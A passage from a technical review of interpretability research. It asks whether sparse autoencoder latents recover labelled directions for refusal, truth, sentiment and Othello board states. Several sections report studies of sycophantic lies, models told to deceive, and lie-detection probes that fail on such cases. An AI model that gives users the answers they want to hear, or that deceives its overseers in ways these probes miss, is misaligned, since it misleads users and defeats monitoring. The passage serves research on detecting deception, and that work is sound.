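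For a question about how to hug someone, the top latents concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a lab, they included infectious disease, death and the apocalypse. For a question about getting a client to pay, they included scams, fakes and concealment. Adding one of these latents made the model refuse, and it usually gave a matching reason. With the infectious disease latent, for example, it declined to help with an experiment on a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

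A researcher could have used labels to compute a direction for any of these concepts, but would first have had to guess that the apocalypse is relevant to a question about bacteria. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary provided the candidate concepts. The labelled direction was still necessary, because without it there would have been nothing to take the gradient of.

The evidence is thin, as the three authors acknowledge. They wrote the prompts by hand, chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and couldn't clearly interpret one of the leading latents for the bacterium question. One reader of the post objected that a model's refusal appears to be determined before it writes its justification, so the stated reasons are only circumstantial evidence about the cause. The gradients and the change from answering to refusing are stronger evidence because they don't depend on those reasons.

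## Case studies of the truth direction

A latent that separated statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false would be more useful than a refusal latent, because lies are harder to notice than refusals. A truth latent is also harder to look for, because researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the direction they compute from labels represents truth or only something correlated with it.

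### Sentences with one right answer

Early truth probes often failed on new kinds of sentence, which suggested that they had learned something other than truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated this in Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple, uncontroversial statements. Each of their main sets followed a template and kept to one topic, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Other sets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or". A control set contained no facts, only texts ending in either the continuation that a LLaMA model rated most likely or the 100th most likely one.

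To find where the model stores whether a statement is true, they ran the 13-billion-parameter model on two prompts that differed in one word, so that the last statement placed either Toronto or Chicago in Canada. They copied activations from the true prompt into the run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Apart from the city's name and the prompt's final tokens, the positions where copying affected the answer were the end of the statement and its full stop. They then subtracted the mean activation for false statements at those positions from the mean for true ones.

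The direction transferred between topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations with all three probing methods. Probes trained on the control set did well on datasets where true text is also likely text, but did worse than chance on some datasets where it isn't.

Then they tested whether the direction changed behaviour. They added it to the activations at the end of false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured

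$$\text{effect} = \frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $D$ is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", averaged over the true or the false statements, and the star marks runs with the direction added. An effect of 0 means no change. At 1, the model endorses false statements as confidently as true ones. For the reverse test, true and false change places. These are the results in the 13B model, with Spanish translations as the test statements:

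| Training statements | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false | Logistic probe, false to true | Logistic probe, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Control set (likely or unlikely text) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

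The difference of means performed much better than the logistic probe here, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70B model, the gap mostly closed for the factual datasets.

In the last row, a direction for likely text, computed without any factual statements, changed the model's verdicts more than the direction from the paired number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations. If so, a dictionary latent for predictable text could pass the same intervention test, and a researcher might well mistake it for a truth latent. Marks and Tegmark also concede that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

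### What "not" does to the direction

Their plots already showed that one direction was not enough to separate true from false statements. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separate along the same axis as their negations, but in the opposite direction. At layer 12 the two axes are roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they line up.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, explained the pattern with two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

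$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a second one whose sign depends on the wording. For affirmative statements the difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$, and for negated ones it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two differences is

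$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

This is negative when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, zero when their lengths are equal, and positive when $t_G$ is longer, which would explain all three stages in the LLaMA plots. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can isolate $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier this way, and it detected lies in a set of role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

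The product $\tau p$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So $t_P$ tracks whether the two names belong together, much like the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had suspected of being mistaken for truth.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how badly this can mislead, mainly in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. He used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level and a value near 0 means the ranking is reversed. An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on those. The cosine between the affirmative and negated axes was −0.415, which by the formula above makes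 $t_P$ about one and a half times as long as $t_G$. A latent that fired whenever two names belong together would then have a cosine of about 0.84 with the affirmative "truth" direction but be wrong about nearly every negated sentence.

Vicidomini also tried to recover the structure with fewer labels. He paired sentences that differed only in truth, mixed affirmative and negated pairs together, and extracted the dominant direction of the differences. This calculation doesn't depend on which sentence in a pair is true. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction, so the largest shared variation reflected association more than general truth. This is some reason to expect that SAE dictionaries will also have trouble isolating general truth, though SAEs optimise a different objective.

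### Lies that truth probes miss

Negation was one of several failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

The researchers then built a set of sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding a biography that claimed expertise and stating the answer the user favoured. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its own answer for the user's. The truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, which is close to guessing.

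The probes did no better on statements made under the instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements in this setting as lies, because they break the user's expectation. A probe that kept tracking literal truth would therefore have scored near 0, so the probes seem to have tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

Chat training appears to be partly responsible for the sycophancy result. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

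Training on all the sets at once gave a probe that worked on all of them, so a general direction does exist, and single-topic training had failed to find it. Ying and colleagues found five such directions, mutually perpendicular and each accurate across the sets, by repeatedly removing the direction they had found from the activations and training again. After removing these shared directions, they found others that worked for one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the topic-specific directions raised the model's preference for correct answers by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction they tested mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

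One of their results bears directly on how to test a dictionary. The cosine between two probes predicted only loosely how well one would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.56$). A version weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations did far better ($R^2 = 0.98$):

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

The correlation between the scores that two directions give to the same texts can differ from the cosine between the directions, because cosine also counts the thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. A latent could therefore have a modest cosine with a truth probe and still rank statements in almost the same order, or have a fairly high cosine and rank them differently.

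As with refusal, interventions on truth have found a cone of directions instead of a single one. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for perpendicular vectors that each turn a "No" into a "Yes" on false statements when added, and a "Yes" into a "No" on true statements when removed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, directions sampled from a five-dimensional cone switched every answer, and in Gemma 2 9B they switched 97%. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% for two dimensions to 27% for five. But a vector that made the model say "Yes" regardless of the statement would satisfy both conditions, so some of these dimensions may affect the answer but have little to do with whether the statement is true.

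### Latents under instructions to lie

Researchers comparing a dictionary with "the truth direction" therefore have several candidates to choose from. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did not compare their latents with any of them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts, one that told the model to be honest, one that told it to be deceptive, and one that gave neither instruction. They used public SAEs with about 128,000 latents per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma.

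In Llama, the average latent activations under the honest and neutral prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The average activations under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from these between layers 10 and 16. Long and colleagues ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the deceptive and honest prompts, and examined the top two at several layers. One latent at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues call such latents an "honesty subspace".

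Long and colleagues compared the same statements under different instructions. Both sides of the comparison include true and false statements, so a truth latent would largely cancel out. The remaining differences come from whatever the instruction changes, including the wording, since the deceptive prompt contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". The models also followed the instruction unevenly. When told to lie, Gemma still answered 16% of affirmative statements and 44% of negated ones correctly. The latents respond to being told to lie, and finding them required labels for the prompt. Long and colleagues ran no interventions. They report no match with the truth direction, by a single latent or by a group, because they didn't test for one.

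### A truth probe split into latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) came closest to a proper test in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They recomputed the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 under the deceptive prompt, and asked which of 16,384 latents account for it. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They ranked the latents by the size of the dot product between decoder vector and truth direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in the latent shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but most of the latents with the largest dot products are not among those to which the answer is most sensitive.

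Next they removed groups of latents and counted how many answers changed. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers. Removing 16 latents that were high on both lists changed 12.1%, while removing the 16 with the largest dot products changed 6.8% and removing 16 random ones changed 0.7%. The team also fitted a sparse set of weights that reproduced the probe's score from as few latents as possible, taking account of how strongly each one fires. Removing the top 16 by that method changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the full direction. Only 3 of those 16 were among the 16 with the largest dot products, so the usual method of comparing directions would have missed most of them in this case.

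A small group of latents did match the truth direction on the intervention test. But the team used the labelled direction to choose both the 16 shared latents and the fitted ones, and the procedure would not have identified them without the probe. The dictionary can express the truth direction in a few terms, much as other dictionaries could for refusal.

There are two further reasons for caution. The gap between the shared latents and those that only resembled the probe was much smaller when the team chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers and the others changed 8.5%. Almost all the changes were also from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one run of 800 statements). Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents carry the evidence for truth. But they read the activations at the last token before the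 answer, where latents that only make the model more likely to output "True" would produce the same pattern.

### Directions trained on latents

In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) report a "truth direction" among the latents of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of up to 1,000 questions, they asked the model whether a right answer was correct and whether a wrong one was. They then trained a logistic probe to tell the two cases apart from the latent activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Because the probe used labels to combine the latents into a direction, the result is not a rediscovery by the SAEs, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

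The "hypocrisy gap" is a test for sycophancy that uses this direction. A user asserts a wrong answer, and the model explains itself and either agrees or disagrees. The gap is the direction's score when the model considers the right answer without pressure, minus its average score over the explanation. It detected sycophantic agreement with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma, 0.55 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for a baseline taken from the model's own output probabilities.

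The explanation's score alone had an AUROC of 0.24 in Gemma and 0.36 in Llama. Shiromani and colleagues read this as a poor signal, but an AUROC that far below 0.5 is informative because the score can be reversed. Reversing it gives 0.76 and 0.64, better than the gap itself. So in those two models, the part of the measure meant to capture what the model believes adds nothing. Shiromani and colleagues also don't compare their probe with one trained on the raw activations, so the dictionary's contribution is unknown.

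SAEs that Shiromani and colleagues trained from scratch on the sycophancy task did worse, at about 0.53 in all three models they tried. Fine-tuning existing SAEs on the task raised the figure to 0.96 for Gemma 7B and 0.94 for Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning loss, as printed, has no term for reconstructing the activation. It multiplies the latent activations from the neutral question by those from the explanation, so minimising it would push the two apart, although they describe it as bringing them together. Either way, the training used pairs built for this contrast. Shiromani and colleagues say they aimed to sharpen the separation between behaviours, not to find interpretable concepts.

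Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained the same probes twice on Gemma 2 27B, once on the raw activations at about two-thirds depth and once on the 131,072 latents of an SAE for that layer. They used 1,000 training examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark.

| Kind of lie | Logistic probe, activations | Logistic probe, latents | Upper bound, activations | Upper bound, latents |
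|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human or AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the two inputs perform similarly. The first two columns only weakly support this, since most of the scores are near chance or below it, and two probes that both fail will look alike. The upper bounds are more useful. To get them, the team asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, then trained and tested a probe within each set. The close agreement between these scores means that the SAE keeps nearly all the information that a probe can use. It doesn't mean that any latent stands for deception, because the probes were trained on labels and could use all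 131,072 latents at once.

### Truth as a mixture

None of these four studies reports a latent that matches the truth direction and was found without labels. Such a latent could still exist, because the studies mostly examined groups of latents or trained a probe on the whole dictionary. On present evidence, sparse autoencoders have at best partly rediscovered the truth direction, through the 16 latents in Gemma 2 9B. They have failed to rediscover it if the standard is a single latent like the one for refusal in Qwen, which came from a dictionary trained on chat data.

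When a dictionary has no feature matching a truth probe, the probe may be at fault. If "truth" is a combination of several features, a dictionary is right to list them separately and have no entry for the combination. A good deal of the probing evidence fits this explanation. A large share of the affirmative truth direction is plain association. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be sums of topic-specific ones, and that only the topic-specific ones affect the model's output. Vicidomini found that a single axis did nearly as well as a full probe on 45 pairs of well-known facts (0.94 against 0.99) but much worse on a mixture of two harder datasets (0.64 against 0.84), as one would expect if the direction changes with the material.

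The mix of latents that makes up a truth probe also depends on how the probe is trained. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic truth probes with different strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy never fell below 98%, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed so much that at the strongest setting only 7% of the latents on either list appeared on both. If equally accurate probes can rely on such different latents, the absence of a single truth direction from a dictionary is weak evidence of a flaw in the dictionary.

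However, larger models may represent truth in a more unified way. In LLaMA-2 13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70B model both kinds of comparison shared one direction. The four dictionary studies used models of 27 billion parameters or fewer, where a unified truth feature may be least likely to exist.

Defenders of this reply also have to identify the features that they say the probe blended. Bürger's formula gives an easy way to check a candidate, using affirmative and negated statements, half of each kind true. A latent for association should fire on true affirmative statements and false negated ones, while a latent for truth should fire on true statements of both kinds. Applying this check to the 16 latents in Gemma 2 9B could distinguish two explanations. If the latents track different things,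 such as association, likely text and the coming answer, the probe had blended them. If each latent fires for true statements on a different topic, the model may well have one truth feature that the dictionary has split, and the dictionary would be at fault.

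## Case studies of sentiment and emotion directions

Sentiment should be easier for a sparse autoencoder to capture than truth, because people mostly agree on whether a film review is positive and ordinary text contains a lot of praise and complaint. Gao and colleagues gave sentiment as an example of a feature that a high-quality autoencoder should contain. Researchers had found it inside a language model as early as 2017, years before the field began applying sparse autoencoders to such models.

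### One unit among 4,096

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then trained logistic classifiers on the network's 4,096 units to sort reviews into positive and negative, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. One unit stood out when they inspected the weights. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

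In an intervention test, holding the unit at +1 while the network generated text produced positive reviews, and holding it at −1 produced negative ones, though some of these included a positive sentence.

The discovery was only partly unsupervised, because the network learned the unit without labels but the researchers needed labels to identify it and set the threshold. Similarly, an SAE learns its latents without labels, and a single-latent probe uses labels to choose one and set a threshold. Sentiment also had some influence on the training, because the team chose a corpus that resembled the sentiment tasks they planned to test. The choice of text mattered for the Qwen refusal latent as well.

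### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues compared five methods for finding a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, two of which use no labels. K-means clustering splits the activations into two groups of similar points, and the direction runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity with the difference-of-means direction was 0.83 for k-means and 0.95 for PCA.

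However, all five methods used activations from short template reviews ("I thought this movie was" followed by an adjective), and the team had chosen adjectives that were clearly positive or clearly negative. Little else varied between the reviews, so a method for finding the main difference was likely to find sentiment. An SAE trained on general text does not have this advantage.

For causal tests, the team moved to Pythia 1.4B, an open model from EleutherAI. They paired texts of opposite sentiment, ran the model on one text, and replaced its activation along the direction with the value from the other. They then counted how often the model's preference switched between a positive and a negative answer. The real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film review sentences rated by people.

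| Method | Labels used in fitting | Template reviews switched | Real reviews switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | Yes | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | Yes | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | Yes | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | No | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | No | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | No | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search trains a direction specifically to change the model's answer when activations are swapped along it, so part of its lead comes from that training objective. Among the other methods, using labels made only a modest difference on real reviews.

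Negation was less of a problem for sentiment directions than for the early truth probes. In phrases such as "You never fail", the word "fail" scores as negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and as positive a few layers later. The score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method.

Pythia 2.8B apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. Removing the sentiment direction from every token of reviews that the model had classified correctly lowered its accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. A latent that fires on "terrible" and "wonderful" but not on commas would therefore match only part of what the direction does, even if its decoder vector were perfectly aligned with it.

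### Sentiment in sparse codes

The first attempts with SAEs were discouraging. In a test from autumn 2023 on two small Pythia models, film review classifiers were consistently less accurate when they used the sparse codes than when they used the raw activations. Part of the explanation is that some of these early dictionaries captured very little. A reader who examined the code found that, at one early layer, only two latents fired on any of the reviews, so the classifier there had just two numbers to work with. In the last layers hundreds of latents fired, but the sparse codes still did worse.

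Later work has made the same kind of comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, compares classifiers that use 1, 20 or 100 latents with classifiers that use full activations, on texts that include film and Amazon reviews. This measures how much sentiment information a few latents carry, but not whether any of them points along the direction found with labels.

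No study seems to have compared a sentiment direction found with labels to sparse autoencoder latents, although researchers have made this comparison for refusal and truth. It would be easy to run on GPT-2 small, which already has a labelled sentiment direction and several sparse autoencoders. For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of emotion latents.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that 310 of 16,384 sparse autoencoder latents fired strongly on emotional text and hardly at all on neutral text. The latent activations for different emotions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. This could mean that many latents respond to emotional charge in general, though latents active on nearly all text would also raise the similarity.

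Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, took up to ten words for each of 26 emotions and counted every latent that any of the words activated. The total was 8,249, about half of a dictionary of similar size for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. That must include many latents for spelling, grammar or topic, so the count is better read as an upper limit on the number of emotion latents. They also found that the latents' activity, compressed to three dimensions, correlated with human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is). This is less surprising because the compression used the emotion labels.

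### Emotion vectors

Other work finds emotion directions from labelled text, without a dictionary. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories in which a character feels one of 171 named emotions, with that emotion as the story's label. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. The team then removed the main axes of variation in neutral text from these vectors. Later studies call this step denoising.

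*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two open models. The main axis among the emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings, with peaks of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The axis depended on which model had written the stories. Its direction also changed from layer to layer, so any comparison with a dictionary would have to use a direction from the same layer.

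Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how much of the sentiment direction such vectors contain. They built eight vectors for two small Qwen2.5 models from GoEmotions, a public dataset of short texts with emotion labels. Four of the emotions were positive (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four negative (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). For the sentiment direction $d$ they used the difference of means between positive and negative texts. Coverage is the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by the emotion vectors:

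$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q Q^\top d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. The space has seven dimensions because the eight vectors sum to zero. The team also averaged the positive vectors, subtracted the average of the negative ones, and took the cosine between this single valence direction and $d$.

| Model | Texts | Coverage, raw | Coverage, denoised | Coverage, random space | Cosine, raw | Cosine, denoised |
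|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Tweets | 59.4% | 66.9% | 1.1% | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3B | Tweets | 57.4% | 62.9% | 0.5% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.5B | Film reviews | 49.5% | 50.2% | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 3B | Film reviews | 40.9% | 40.5% | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The highest figures, 63% and 67%, apply only to tweets. On film reviews, the emotion vectors covered half of the sentiment direction or less. One possible reason is that a review can praise a harrowing film, so its verdict and its emotions conflict more often than they do in a tweet.

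Before denoising, two directions in the smaller model that both run from negative to positive had a cosine of 0.04, which most people would take to mean that they are unrelated. Denoising removed one component, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text, and the cosine rose to 0.60. Apparently, subtracting averages had left enough of this component to dominate the cosine. A sparse autoencoder latent could fail a cosine test against a labelled direction that hasn't been denoised for the same reason.

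In interventions, the valence and sentiment directions also matched more closely on tweets than on film reviews. Khan and colleagues added the denoised valence direction to the 3B model's activations, scaled to 5% of the activation's size. On tweets, this shifted the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" by 1.21 in log-probability, compared with 1.31 for the labelled sentiment direction and 0.59 for the strongest of 50 random directions. On film reviews, the valence direction had about half the effect of the sentiment direction.

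Removing the emotion space lowered the 3B model's accuracy on tweets by 9.7 percentage points, while removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by 0.5. But the emotion space holds a much larger share of the activation. When the team scaled the two removals to the same size, the gap fell to 1.1 points on tweets, and there was no statistically reliable difference on film reviews.

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) describes his valence axis as label-free. He wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations for each category, and took the axis along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama 3 8B, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.772 on film reviews, while a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828. The axis therefore had about 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing, though Radwan describes its score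 as 93% of the supervised result. Removing the axis lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three models, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point.

The axis is label-free only in that nobody marked the passages as positive or negative. Radwan sorted them by emotion, and apart from the neutral category, the emotions were evenly divided between pleasant and unpleasant. Khan and colleagues created a similar contrast by choosing four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions. Their coverage figures therefore measure agreement between two sets of labels, and none of the emotion-vector results shows a dictionary recovering sentiment.

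### One latent, two or many

The unit that Radford and colleagues found could take negative values, so one unit covered both praise and complaint. A latent in a standard SAE can't go below zero. If a model stores sentiment on a single axis $r$ with a strength $s$ that can have either sign, the dictionary needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors:

$$s\,r = \max(s, 0)\,r + \max(-s, 0)\,(-r)$$

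Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, regard this as a defect and use positive and negative sentiment as one of their examples. Their alternative SAE keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. But the latent they display distinguishes "man" from "woman", and they don't show one for sentiment.

The model also may not represent sentiment along a single axis. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for emotionally loaded words, whether good or bad. Call that direction $x$ and the sentiment direction $y$. Adding the two gives a vector $p$ that stands for praise, and subtracting $y$ from $x$ gives a vector $n$ that stands for complaint. The pair $x, y$ spans the same plane as the pair $p, n$, so Tigges and colleagues considered the question of which pair is right to be poorly defined.

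The basic SAE penalty is lower for one latent along $p$ than for two latents along $x$ and $y$, so training should favour one latent for positive text and another for negative text. Neither would match the labelled direction closely, because for two decoder vectors $p$ and $n$ scaled to length one,

$$\cos(p,\; p - n) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(p, n)}{2}}$$

Suppose a positive and a negative sentiment latent have decoder vectors $p$ and $n$ of equal length. If the vectors are at right angles, each has a cosine similarity of magnitude 0.71 with their difference, $p - n$. A dictionary could therefore contain a perfect pair of sentiment latents, with $p - n$ matching the labelled direction exactly, and neither latent alone would reach a threshold of 0.8.

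Such pairs may be unusual. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained signed dictionaries on two small models and ran a blinded audit of what each latent's two ends stood for. The judges could rarely name opposite meanings for the two ends. The same was true of pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors in an ordinary SAE. One signed latent had the name of a campaign group, Parent Revolution, at one end and Murdoch-owned media outlets at the other. Allowing negative values evidently does not guarantee a meaningful two-ended axis, though sentiment, which the audit did not specifically look for, could be an exception.

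SAEs most likely spread sentiment over many latents, some for positive text and some for negative. Tigges and colleagues also suspected this, and wondered whether their direction was only the main axis among several used for different sentiment tasks. The count of 310 emotion latents is consistent with this, but nobody has shown that they add up to the sentiment direction or that they divide it by topic.

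## Controlled tests where the features are known in advance

Measuring a dictionary's recall requires a full list of the features a model represents, and nobody has that list for a language model. The case studies of refusal, truth and sentiment each checked only one feature. To learn whether a dictionary finds most of a model's features, researchers need a setting where the list is complete or nearly so. They have used board games, where the rules fix what there is to know about a position; a narrow language task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out; and artificial data, into which they put the features themselves.

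### Othello squares

OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello to predict the next move. Its input is a list of moves, with no board, yet probes can read the state of every square from its activations. The first probes to do this were non-linear. Linear probes worked poorly until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that a linear probe with these labels is about 99.4% accurate in the later layers. Changing the activations along the directions these probes find also changes the model's next move. Even in this controlled test, the list of known features depended on somebody guessing the right concept.

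An experiment in early 2024 tested sparse autoencoders on Othello board states. The researcher trained a new OthelloGPT on 640,000 games and fitted probes for the three states (empty, mine, yours) of each of the 64 squares. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents and counted a board feature as found if a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.9 for it. The autoencoder found 9 of the 180.

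All nine latents tracked whether a square was empty. This is the easiest thing to know about a square, because it depends only on whether the square has already appeared in the list of moves, while the owner of a disc also depends on every later capture. Ten dictionaries trained from different random starting points learned the same simple features, so bad luck in training doesn't explain the misses.

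The set-up explains some of the misses. This OthelloGPT got 5% of its next-move predictions wrong, far more than the original model, and the dictionary was small. When the researcher switched to an earlier layer and gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, the count rose from nine to 33 of 180, or 18%. However, a second team studied the better-trained original model at the same late layer and reported results very similar to the first count of nine.

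Some readers objected that the sparsity penalty favours a latent for a common combination of discs over separate latents for each disc, so a dictionary could represent the whole board in a form that the test misses. One latent in this dictionary fired when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs. If the objection is right, combining several latents should reveal the state of each square even where no single latent does.

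### The coverage score

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested both possibilities on OthelloGPT and on a chess model of the same design. The chess model learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model, and each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents. Their list of board properties has 128 entries for Othello (64 squares times two owners) and 768 for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece).

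Their first score, coverage, asks whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of the highest value it ever reaches. Its precision $P$ is the share of its "on" positions that have the property, and its sensitivity $S$ is the share of positions with the property where it is on. (Sensitivity is usually called recall as well, but it concerns one latent and not the list.) The F1 score combines the two:

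$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

Coverage takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property, then averages over the set of properties $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is latent $i$ switched on at threshold $t$.

Suppose three properties each hold in 20 of 100 positions. For the first, one latent is on in 25 positions, including all 20 correct ones, so its precision is 0.8, its sensitivity is 1 and its F1 is 0.89. For the second, the best latent is on in only 5 positions, all correct, so its precision is 1, its sensitivity is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. No latent in the dictionary tracks the third property. The best available one is always on, with a precision of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 1, and its F1 is still 0.33. Coverage is the average of the three F1 scores, 0.54, although only one of the three properties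 has a latent that most people would call a match.

The second score, board reconstruction, combines the predictions of many latents. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find which properties each latent predicted with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its high-precision latents was on, and computed the F1 of the whole predicted board. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" would get low coverage for both pieces, because each often appears without the other, but it helps to reconstruct the board whenever it is on.

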